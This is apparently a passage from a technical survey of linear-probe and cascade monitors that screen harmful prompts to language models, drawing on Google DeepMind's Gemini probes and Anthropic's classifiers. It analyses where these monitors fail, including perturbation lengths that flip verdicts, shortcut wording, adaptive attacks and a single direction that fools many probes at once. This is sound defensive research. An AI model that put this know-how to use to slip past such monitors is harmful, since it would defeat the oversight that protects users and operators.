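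*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found signs of both effects. The probes were trained on prompts from XSTest, a set of 450 in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, because the harmful OR-Bench prompts scored lower as a group. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also flag many harmless prompts, since AUROC on OR-Bench was only 0.67 to 0.84. At their default threshold, the probes already flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, which are designed to sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

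Harmless requests can cross a probe's boundary when they share a topic with harmful ones. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five models to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions, using the direction between the class means. The thresholds were set to catch about 95% of harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. The harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but the probes also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests, compared with at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. AUROC, which also compares requests from different pairs, fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. Choosing new thresholds on some of the pairs and testing them on the others still left an average error of 23% to 33%.

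Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same data, made the opposite mistake of missing harmful requests. They caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests and flagged at most 21% of the harmless ones.

A new data source can lower a probe's performance more than rewording does. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the two effects separately with probes that judged whether answers to medical exam questions were correct. Rewriting the material as patient questions, clinical notes or casual messages lowered AUROC by about 0.10 on average. Moving to two other collections of exam questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21.

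### Class means and optimised boundaries

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared several ways of drawing a boundary. They used nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven benchmarks of safe and unsafe prompts. At every layer, they read the activation at the last token before the model's reply and scored it by three rules:

- **Class means:** the distance to the mean unsafe activation minus the distance to the mean safe one.
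- **Nearest neighbours:** the average distance to the eight nearest unsafe training examples minus the average distance to the eight nearest safe ones, measured by angle.
- **Optimised boundary:** the score from a logistic regression on standardised activations.

Sim and Park call all three scores margins, but none of them is the distance to the boundary. For the class means, let a and b be an activation's distances to the two means, D the distance between the means, and d the signed distance to the flat boundary halfway between them. Then a² − b² = 2Dd, so the score is

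a − b = 2Dd / (a + b)

This has the same sign as d but shrinks when the activation is far from both means. The optimised boundary's score isn't divided by the length of w. The results therefore show how well each rule separates the classes, but not how large a perturbation would flip a verdict.

In the simplest comparison, a final logistic regression combined the scores from all layers. On new prompts from familiar benchmarks, optimised boundaries had an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.911 for a class-mean version, which projects each activation onto the line between the class means. At a 1% false alarm rate, the optimised boundaries had a catch rate of 38.5%, and the class-mean version had 28.0%.

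Sim and Park then trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, leaving out a different one each time. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the nine models.

| Benchmark left out | Class means | Optimised boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| BeaverTails | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
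| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.889 | 0.889 |

Class means no longer did worse than optimised boundaries, but neither method was better overall. Class means did better in all nine models on ToxicChat and JBB-Behaviors, while optimised boundaries did better in all nine on DoNotAnswer, so the differences between benchmarks are unlikely to be noise.

Sim and Park chose ToxicChat, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails as the hard benchmarks before comparing the methods. For these they report a second comparison, in which each rule gets a fuller summary of its scores across the layers. Class means had an AUROC of 0.837, optimised boundaries 0.825 and nearest neighbours 0.789. At 5% false alarms, they caught 37.5%, 33.8% and 20.2% of unsafe prompts, respectively. The class means' lead probably depends on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. In the table, optimised boundaries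 are slightly ahead on the other two taken together, at 0.83 to 0.82.

Sim and Park also measured how far apart the two classes scored, relative to the spread within each class. For optimised boundaries, this separation fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the hard benchmarks left out of training. For boundaries based on class means, it fell only from 1.05 to 0.96.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of new data, because the 2.80 comes from the examples used to fit the boundaries. On new prompts from familiar benchmarks, the best single-layer logistic probes had an AUROC of about 0.94, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.6 if scores are bell-shaped. By this rough estimate, ordinary overfitting explains more than half of the fall. Class means overfit much less because they involve no search for the best weights.

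An optimised boundary can also tilt towards features that separate the training classes by a small but very consistent amount. In the earlier two-feature example, if the narrow feature no longer distinguishes the classes on a new benchmark, the unregularised probe's AUROC falls from almost 1 to 0.71, while the probe with λ = 0.01, whose boundary is close to the class-mean one, stays at 0.998. If the wide feature fails instead, the unregularised probe still separates the classes almost perfectly and the λ = 0.01 probe drops to chance.

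### A class-mean monitor on reworded prompts

Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, also uses class means. At each layer, it computes the activation's cosine similarity to the mean harmful activation and subtracts its cosine similarity to the mean harmless one. It averages these differences over all layers and flags the prompt if the average is zero or more.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard on 15 models. They compared 38 readers, each combining a scoring rule, a training set and a reading position. On unseen prompts from the training sources, the activation monitors all had AUROCs of at least 0.998, too close to tell which was best. So the main test used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded so that their wording suggested the wrong class, such as a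 harmless request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

Latent Guard had a median AUROC of 0.62 when it read the last token of the user's request. A word-count classifier had 0.75 and did better in every model. The word-count classifier was trained on 2,000 examples per class and Latent Guard on 100, but giving Latent Guard the larger training set raised its AUROC only to 0.65. All classifiers in the table were trained on 2,000 examples per class.

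| Classifier | Median AUROC on reworded prompts |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 |
| Class-mean direction at one layer | 0.74 |
| Word counts | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression on sentence embeddings | 0.79 |
| Linear probe at one layer | 0.81 |

The sentence embeddings came from a separate, small language model with no access to the larger model's activations. Their result was so close to the linear probe's that reading those activations seems to have added little on this test. However, the probe did clearly better on harmful requests with a legitimate-sounding justification.

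The rewording also caused many more false alarms. At a threshold where the linear probe flagged about 1% of plain harmless prompts, it flagged 35% of the reworded ones.

### Do the two results conflict?

Class means did better in Sim and Park's tests on some unfamiliar benchmarks, while trained probes clearly beat Latent Guard on reworded prompts. Part of the difference comes from the token position at which the monitors read activations. Sim and Park used the last token before the reply, which comes after the fixed formatting that follows the user's message. Moving Latent Guard to that position raised its AUROC on the reworded prompts from 0.62 to 0.78.

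Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar also compared catch rates after setting each monitor's threshold to flag the same share of harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. With 2,000 training examples per class, Latent Guard, which uses class means, caught 44% of harmful prompts at the later position, while a linear probe caught 30%. Class means can therefore outperform an extensively trained probe at that position, as they did on Sim and Park's hard benchmarks.

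The reason these boundaries keep their margin may limit their use as a safety check. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Latent Guard's scores at the later position tended to match each model's own decision, which a score that depended only on the prompt couldn't do. They conclude that it detects whether the model is going to refuse. Such a monitor can't catch a harmful request that the model has no tendency to refuse. The same signal may have helped class means carry over between benchmarks in Geometry-Lite, but Sim and Park didn't test for this.

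The results also depend on which class-mean rule is used. Geometry-Lite trains a final classifier to weight the layers, whereas Latent Guard weights them equally. In the table of reworded prompts, using the class-mean direction at a single layer closes more than half of the gap between Latent Guard and the linear probe, and learning a better direction closes the rest.

The learned direction probably helped because of the test data. Sim and Park tested on existing benchmarks and note that easy cases with obvious wording dominate their average results. In the reworded prompts, the wording suggests the wrong label. If wording accounts for much of the distance between the class means, this resembles the case in which the wide feature fails. The linear probe had turned about 71° away from the class-mean direction after training on 2,000 examples per class, many of them harmless requests that sound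 harmful. In this case, the large tilt accompanied better performance on unfamiliar prompts. Schwarz also found that logistic regression had an AUROC 0.015 to 0.097 higher than class means on the same-topic pairs in all five models.

The two results are therefore compatible, and neither rule is more robust in general. A direct comparison would test Geometry-Lite's classifiers on the reworded prompts at both reading positions.

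### Wide margins along the wrong feature

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes for malicious prompts mostly learn how such prompts are phrased and which words they contain. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets. But a Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTails caught only 29% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench. These figures use a fixed threshold, so changing it might have recovered some of the loss.

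Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased a selection of these prompts, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain words such as "kill" in harmless contexts. When asked directly, the language models recognised at least 96% of the harmful requests and nearly all of the harmless ones, which shows that they could make the distinction but the probes had learned something else.

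A wide margin doesn't prevent this. Suppose a probe reads two features, harmfulness and alarming wording. Harmfulness is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and alarming wording is +3 when present and −3 when absent. In the training data the two always agree, so every harmful example is at (1, 3) and every harmless one is at (−1, −3). The maximum-margin boundary has w = (1, 3) and a margin of √10, or about 3.2. A boundary that used only harmfulness would have a margin of 1, so training for a wide margin favours the boundary that relies mainly on wording.

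A harmless request with alarming words, at (−1, 3), scores −1 + 9 = 8, so the probe flags it. The request is 8 / √10, or about 2.5, from the boundary, so small perturbations can't correct the mistake. A harmful request in mild language, at (1, −3), gets a wrong "harmless" verdict that is just as stable. Tests with rounding errors or random noise would make this probe look robust.

In this example, adding both kinds of exception to the training data makes the maximum-margin boundary ignore wording completely. With realistic data, a few exceptions may not be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that maximum-margin classifiers can rely on a misleading feature even when the right features predict every training label. Fitting many varied examples with the right features alone can take a long weight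 vector. A shorter one is enough if the classifier uses the misleading feature for the majority of examples and the right features only to correct the exceptions. In an experiment with handwritten digits and an artificial background colour, they reversed the link between colour and class at test time. Accuracy fell further when colour and class had matched more closely in training.

Developers can make such shortcuts less useful by adding harmless training examples that closely match the harmful ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies probes that detect malicious instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads. A standard probe flagged 70% to 80% of "clean twins", which had the same material in the same position but no planted instruction. The paper proposes including such twins in training.

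Schwarz found that training on same-topic pairs raised AUROC to between 0.98 and 0.995 on held-out pairs, and to at least 0.93 on two other collections of pairs. But text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs also reached 0.87 to 0.96, so even these pairs contained words that helped predict the label.

Matched examples are just as important in testing. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that harmfulness probes seemed to transfer almost perfectly between languages when the harmless test prompts were obviously harmless. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the probes lost most of their ability to tell the two apart, especially in languages with little training data.

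Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier trained on the same examples is an easy way to check whether the probe has learned more than wording. In Tsatsos's experiments, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of the best text-only classifier on XSTest. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.20 in one model to 0.03 in another.

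## Google's Gemini probes: sending verdicts near the boundary to a stronger model

Rounding errors flip a probe's verdict only when an activation is already close to the boundary, and many of the flips caused by typos probably happen there too. An operator can send these cases to a slower but more capable classifier. This is called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested cascades on probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

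### The task and the test data

The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes a user's prompt. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to pick out because security staff ask about the same weaknesses as attackers, and both kinds of question resemble everyday programming questions. People who ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, for example, are usually just curious.

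The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 conversations that build up to an attack. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different. For example, the ordinary test prompts were all about programming, while those used to set the threshold were not. The biggest difference was length, because the test data included very long prompts and the training set had none. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories, and the attacks hid a harmful request in similar material.

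The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received the prompt together with instructions for classifying it.

| Test set | Linear probe, mean over tokens | Linear probe, highest moving average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary programming prompts | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
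| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| False alarms: long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: conversations that become attacks | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: long attacks | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The weighted error also covers two sets of disguised attacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as misses and 25 times as much as false alarms on harmless security questions. The ranking depends on these weights. When Kramár and colleagues made misses count a fifth as much and reset the thresholds, the selected probe's weighted error was 0.9% and Flash's was 1.3%.

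### Why long inputs defeat an average

Suppose each token of a 200-token harmful request scores 3 and each token of the surrounding code scores −2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the request raises the mean score from −2 to about −1.999. If the weight vector has length 0.5, as in the running example, the probe's verdict is wrong by a margin of almost 4. An attention probe can learn to give more weight to the harmful tokens, but the one Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts still missed 88% of the long attacks.

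Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to set off an alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens would have about a 59% chance of setting off an alarm. The linear probe that used the highest moving average as its score caught nearly all the long attacks but also flagged one in seven of the long harmless prompts.

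As a compromise, the selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. Averaging reduces the influence of one odd token, and using the highest average keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting a harmful passage.

Training on long prompts also works. It cut an attention probe's miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. On public datasets with similar training and test examples, an ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other design, so the more elaborate designs seem to help mainly when the test data differ from the training data.

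### How the cascade decides

The cascade has a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂. It handles each prompt as follows:

1. The probe computes its score.
2. If the score is τ₁ or lower, the verdict is "harmless".
3. If the score is τ₂ or higher, the verdict is "harmful".
4. If the score is between the two, a language model reads the prompt and gives the verdict.

In the last case the probe's score has no further influence.

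The simplest way to set the thresholds is to put them at equal distances on either side of the probe's original threshold. Kramár and colleagues found a better method. They start by sending every validation prompt to the language model, then replace its verdicts with the probe's, working inward from the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they choose the end where the replacement adds less error for each call saved. The error can even fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

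The best band is usually lopsided. Suppose a false alarm costs 50 and a miss costs 5, and that Flash misses 8.6% of attacks and flags 0.3% of ordinary prompts whatever the probe's score. Let p be the probability that a prompt with a given score is an attack, if attacks and ordinary prompts are equally common. The expected costs are

- 5p if the probe says "harmless"
- 50(1 − p) if the probe says "harmful"
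- 0.43p + 0.15(1 − p) if Flash decides

A probe on its own should flag a prompt when p is above 91%. In the cascade, Flash should decide whenever p is between about 3% and 99%. If p is the sigmoid of the probe's score, the single threshold is a score of 2.3 and the band for Flash runs from −3.4 to 4.8, extending more than twice as far below the threshold as above it. Adding a penalty for each call to Flash would narrow the band from both ends.

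### The band as a rule about margins

Dividing a difference in a linear probe's score by ‖w‖ gives a distance between activations. A band of scores from τ₁ to τ₂ is therefore a slab of activations (τ₂ − τ₁) / ‖w‖ thick. With thresholds of −1 and 1 and a weight vector of length 0.5, the slab is 4 thick, and the language model decides every case whose activation lies within 2 of the old boundary.

The activation in the running example has a score of 1.5. It lies at a distance of 1 from the near edge of this slab, 3 from the old boundary and 5 from the far edge. The table shows what a worst-case perturbation does to it.

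| Length of perturbation | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Above 1 | The probe says "harmful" |
| Between 1 and 5 | Between −1 and 1 | The language model decides |
| More than 5 | Below −1 | The probe says "harmless" |

A perturbation of length 4 would have flipped the probe's verdict, but in the cascade it only sends the prompt to the language model. A perturbation of length 6 moves the activation all the way across the slab, so the prompt never reaches the language model. In general, the shortest perturbation that makes the probe itself classify a harmful example as harmless has length (f(x) − τ₁) / ‖w‖. Lowering τ₁ increases this length but sends more traffic to the language model.

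Rounding errors are far too small to cross a slab this thick. A random shift of length 1 typically changes the score by 0.008, so an activation close enough to the old boundary for rounding to flip it is deep inside the slab. Rounding can still push an activation over one of the edges, but this changes the verdict only if the probe and the language model disagree about the prompt. The flip rate at each edge is therefore the usual estimate, from the density formula in the section on rounding, multiplied by the share of cases there on which the two disagree.

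Some larger changes also leave the score inside the slab. In the test by David and colleagues, typos lowered the probe's probability by at least 49 percentage points for 5% of malicious messages. A fall of 49 points would take the running example from 82% to 33%, a score of −0.7, which is still inside the slab. The language model would then have to read the misspelt text, which language models usually do well.

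Gemini's selected probe isn't linear, so equal differences in its score don't correspond to equal distances between activations. Its thresholds still work the same way, but the margin formula doesn't give the largest perturbation they protect against.

### Results and their uncertainty

When the selected probe deferred about 8% of cases to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues put the cost at roughly one-fiftieth of running Flash on everything. Deferring a random 8% of cases would have given an error of about 2.6%, hardly better than the probe's own. The cascade did better than Flash's 2.0% because it deferred cases where the probe was unusually likely to be wrong. Beyond the best deferral rate, deferring more cases raised the error.

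The figures for deferral and cost don't quite match. If every prompt cost the same, deferring 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash throughout, and an appendix gives the deferred share as about 3%. The mismatch may arise because the deferred prompts were shorter than average, since a few prompts of 900,000 tokens can account for most of the computation.

It is uncertain whether the cascade is more accurate than Flash, but its saving in computation is much better established. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about ranking the methods. They also plotted the results by varying the thresholds on the test data. They don't consider this a problem because only one parameter varied, but the lowest point on such a curve tends to look slightly better than it would on new data.

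Part of the uncertainty comes from training. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points (seeds) and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. For the selected design, the median seed had a test error of 2.7%, the chosen one 2.6% and the best one 2.2%. A less stable design had errors of 7.6%, 4.5% and 2.2%, so the probe chosen on validation data was far from the best on test data. The mean-pooled linear probe hardly varied, with errors between 6.1% and 6.4%. Switching from that probe to the best design reduced the error over 13 times as much as choosing a good seed typically did.

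Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a design with a weighted error of 2.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the selected probe's 2.6%.

### Other ways to decide what to defer

McKenzie and colleagues defer a fixed percentage of cases to the language model, those with scores ranked closest to the median. They then average the probe's probability with the language model's. If the final threshold is 50%, the probe's 82% in the running example would be overturned only if the language model's probability was below 18%.

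Choosing cases by rank helps when a new writing style shifts every score by the same amount, because the same cases still go to the language model. But the median is near the boundary only when the two classes are about equally common, as they were in these test sets. If 1% of conversations are high-stakes and the probe ranks them well, the boundary should be around the 99th percentile. Deferring the middle 10% would then send the language model cases that are almost all clearly harmless.

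On the balanced test sets, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B that read only the 40% of cases nearest the median gave the same AUROC as when it read every case. Even a 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe when used alone improved the combined result, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. With the strongest language model, prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade saved computation but did not raise the best AUROC.

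Anthropic's 2025 study of monitors that need little compute, by Cunningham and colleagues, used a single threshold. The first stage passes everything above the threshold to a large classifier and treats everything below it as harmless. The probe therefore can't raise a false alarm by itself, however high its score. In the last section's example, a harmless request with alarming words scored 8, which a cascade with two thresholds would probably flag without further checks. With one threshold, the large classifier could correct the mistake. Both systems would miss the example's harmful request in mild language, which scored −8.

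The best first stages cut compute by more than a factor of ten with little loss of performance. If the first stage uses 0.1% as much compute as the large classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 5.1% of the original compute. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to uncorrelated errors, since a first stage with a low threshold can clear many prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged, while clearing few real attacks. The linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham and colleagues, is also the first stage of a cascade.

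A cascade doesn't have to include a second language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms to its score when the result is uncertain. The term of degree k is

λ₁(u₁·x)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·x)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·x)ᵏ

where training determines the vectors u and the numbers λ separately for each degree. The second-degree term can respond to pairs of entries that are large together, which a linear probe can't do. Oldfield and colleagues train the linear probe first, fix its weights, and then train one new term at a time up to the fifth degree. The score is therefore usable after any number of terms.

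At each stage, the classifier stops if its estimated probability of harm is outside a chosen range. With a range from 20% to 80%, it continues only if the score is between −1.4 and 1.4. The running example scores 1.5, so the classifier would stop after the linear probe. A worst-case perturbation of length 1 would lower the score to 1, and the classifier would then compute the second-degree term. Each extra term has about 64 times as many weights as the linear probe, so the saving in computation depends on most prompts stopping early. In tests on Gemma-3-27B, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe.

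On test prompts from WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless requests, the full polynomial raised the F1 score modestly, by 0.04 to 1.35 points across four models. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. By comparison, the linear probe's F1 fell by about 10 to 12 points between validation and test data. The polynomial's terms are all computed from the same averaged activation, so a perturbation that changes the linear score can change the other terms too. A separate language model reading the text is more likely to make different errors.

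### Confident mistakes and deliberate attacks

Deferring uncertain cases works best when a small margin is a good sign that the probe is wrong. *D²-Monitor* (2026) reports that in diffusion language models, which write text by refining it over many steps, the probe is more likely to be wrong about a prompt if its activations repeatedly fall close to the boundary during these steps. The system sends such prompts to a stronger monitor.

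The benefit of deferring also depends on whether the second classifier can do better on the cases it receives. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) proves that deferring by confidence is optimal when the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every input. The rule can fail when that model is good at only some kinds of input, when the labels are noisy, or when the data change after training. Flash, for example, flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions, twice as many as the selected probe, so sending it more of these questions could add false alarms.

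*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) criticises uncertainty-based deferral for ignoring whether the stronger model would correct the probe. Its method compares a separate signal with a threshold set on held-out data, which also lets it decide about each prompt without waiting for a batch. A probe can also be confident and wrong, as the mean-pooled probe probably was on long attacks. Deferring verdicts near the boundary can catch such errors only if the band is wide enough to include them. An operator could estimate how common they are by also sending the stronger model a small random sample of the confident verdicts. According to *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026), researchers have hardly studied how reliable confidence-based deferral is when the data change.

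Deliberate attacks are a harder test than accidental changes, and Cunningham and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at their probes. The people who wrote their attack prompts were trying to defeat other systems and knew nothing about these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the two-stage system may lose its advantage if attackers find the first stage easier to fool, because a prompt that the first stage scores as safe never reaches the second.

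Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. On a test set of automatically disguised requests, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash, the stronger model, still missed 21%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that relying on a single probe for critical safety decisions is risky because people can deliberately evade probes.

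## Anthropic's classifiers: what an ensemble adds to a linear probe

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers into one verdict, so an operator doesn't have to rely on a single probe. Anthropic uses one in the system that screens conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The benefit depends on how different the classifiers are. Several linear probes on the same activation add little, but a probe and a separately trained language model tend to make different mistakes.

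### Averaging probes that read the same activation

Suppose K linear probes read the same activation x. Their average score is

(w₁·x + b₁ + … + w_K·x + b_K) / K = w̄·x + b̄

where w̄ is the average weight vector and b̄ the average constant. The ensemble is therefore another linear probe, with a flat boundary and a margin of |f(x)| / ‖w̄‖.

An averaged probe can have a wider margin than each of the probes it combines, because averaging reduces noise in the weights. Suppose each probe's weight vector consists of a shared part of length 1 and independent noise of length 3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these parts are nearly at right angles, so each weight vector has a length of about √(1² + 3²), or 3.16. Averaging nine of them keeps the shared part and divides the noise by √9, which leaves noise of length 1 and a weight vector of length √2, or 1.41. If the activations hardly vary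 in the directions of the noise, the scores stay about the same and the margin grows by a factor of 3.16 / 1.41, or 2.2. The angle between the weight vector and the shared part falls from 72° to 45°. Adding more probes would widen the margin further, but never to more than 3.16 times that of a single probe.

The gain is smaller when the probes share some of their noise. If half of the noise's squared length is common to all nine probes, averaging shortens the weight vector only to √6, or 2.45, and the margin grows by a factor of 1.3. If all the noise is common, averaging changes neither the vector's length nor the margin.

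Probes that train on the same examples are likely to share most of their noise. Logistic regression with a weight penalty has a single best solution, so training from different random starting points gives almost the same probe. Dividing the examples among the probes makes their noise independent but also larger, because each probe learns from less data. For probes built from class means, these effects cancel exactly, because nine probes trained on equal ninths of the data have the same average weight vector as one probe trained on all of it. A stronger weight penalty also suppresses noise in low-variance directions, and it requires only one probe.

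### Why one perturbation can flip many probes

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that if a flat boundary can separate a dataset's two classes, there is a single direction that lowers the score of every positive training example under every linear classifier that separates the data. The opposite direction raises the score of every negative example.

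That direction comes from the maximum-margin classifier. Its weight vector w* is a weighted sum of the training examples,

w* = α₁y₁x₁ + … + α_n y_n x_n

where yᵢ is +1 or −1, no αᵢ is negative, and the products αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. Take any other separating classifier, with score f(x) = w·x + b. Because the products add up to zero, b cancels out and

w·w* = α₁y₁f(x₁) + … + α_n y_n f(x_n)

Every yᵢf(xᵢ) is positive, so w·w* is positive too. Moving any activation along −w* therefore lowers its score under both classifiers.

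The same sum limits how different the classifiers can be. Let γ* be the maximum margin for the dataset and γ the margin of the other classifier. When both weight vectors have length 1, the αᵢ add up to 1/γ* and each yᵢf(xᵢ) is at least γ, so the cosine of the angle between w and w* is at least γ/γ*. For a probe with 80% of the maximum margin, that angle is at most 37°, and a step of at most 3.75 along −w* brings an example at distance 3 from the probe's boundary to that boundary. So if several probes separate the same activations with wide margins, one fairly short perturbation can flip all their verdicts.

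Other perturbations may not transfer. If two weight vectors are at right angles, the shortest perturbation that flips one probe leaves the other's score unchanged. When two probes have weight vectors of equal length, θ apart, and an example has a margin of m under both, averaging their scores gives a margin of

m / cos(θ/2)

With m = 3, this is 3 for identical probes and 4.2 for probes at right angles.

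Charles and colleagues also consider two classifiers trained on separate random samples of n examples each. With a probability of at least 1 − 4/n², one direction works against both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples from each sample. Here B is the greatest length of the weight vectors, R is the greatest length of the examples, and ρ is the largest share of either sample that isn't on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size. With the running example's lengths of 0.5 and 100, and ρ = 5%, the guarantee covers 54% of the examples when n is 100,000 but none when n is 10,000. Many probes have training sets smaller than that. The theorem also doesn't say how long the perturbation has to be.

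It can be proved that, for certain small neural networks, a direction that works against all of them also works against linear classifiers, while the reverse need not hold. This is a reason to pair a linear probe with a nonlinear classifier.

### Reading from different places

Probes can also differ in which token positions or layers they read. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared two ways of reading activations from four small instruction-tuned models. One used the activation vector at the last token before the reply, and the other took the highest value of each entry in the vector across the prompt's tokens. At the same layer, the two methods' directions for separating harmful from harmless prompts were 73° apart on average.

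Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the activations and trained new classifiers. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 for last-token readings but changed by at most 0.02 for highest-value readings. If a change to a prompt shifted both readings by the same vector, a shift of 3 directly towards one boundary would move the other reading only 0.9 (3 cos 73°) towards its own, because the two directions are 73° apart.

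However, a large angle between two probes doesn't mean that they make different mistakes. In the example with noisy weights, any two of the nine probes are 84° apart, yet they give ordinary activations nearly the same scores. Llorente-Saguer's two directions also worked well on each other's readings, with average AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.940. The study doesn't establish whether the directions reflect one underlying feature or two, and it didn't test an ensemble of them.

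For mistakes on ordinary conversations, the correlation between the scores matters more than the angle. If two classifiers' scores have the same spread s and correlation c, the spread of their average is

s√((1 + c)/2)

Suppose two classifiers each give harmful conversations normally distributed scores, with a mean two standard deviations above the threshold. Each classifier alone misses 2.3% of these conversations. Averaging their scores and keeping the same threshold lowers the miss rate to 2.0% if the correlation between the scores is 0.9, and to 0.7% if it is 0.3.

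### Anthropic's probe

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector. Its score is the sum of one term per layer, so the probe is in effect an ensemble of single-layer probes trained together.

If 46 layers contributed equally, a perturbation confined to one layer would have to be √46, or about 6.8, times as long to flip the verdict as one spread optimally over all of them. The real protection is probably weaker, because each layer passes its activation on to the next, so a change in one layer also changes the later ones.

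The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related information from a model. With false alarms on WildChat limited to 0.1%, about 1.4% of attacks got harmful answers without being flagged by the all-layer probe (the attack success rate). Probes that read every second or every fourth layer did worse.

The probe scores each token and averages the last 16 scores. If one token scores 20 and the 15 around it score −2, the average is about −0.6, so the spike doesn't raise an alarm. Very short and very long windows worked less well. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average in which older scores gradually count less, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

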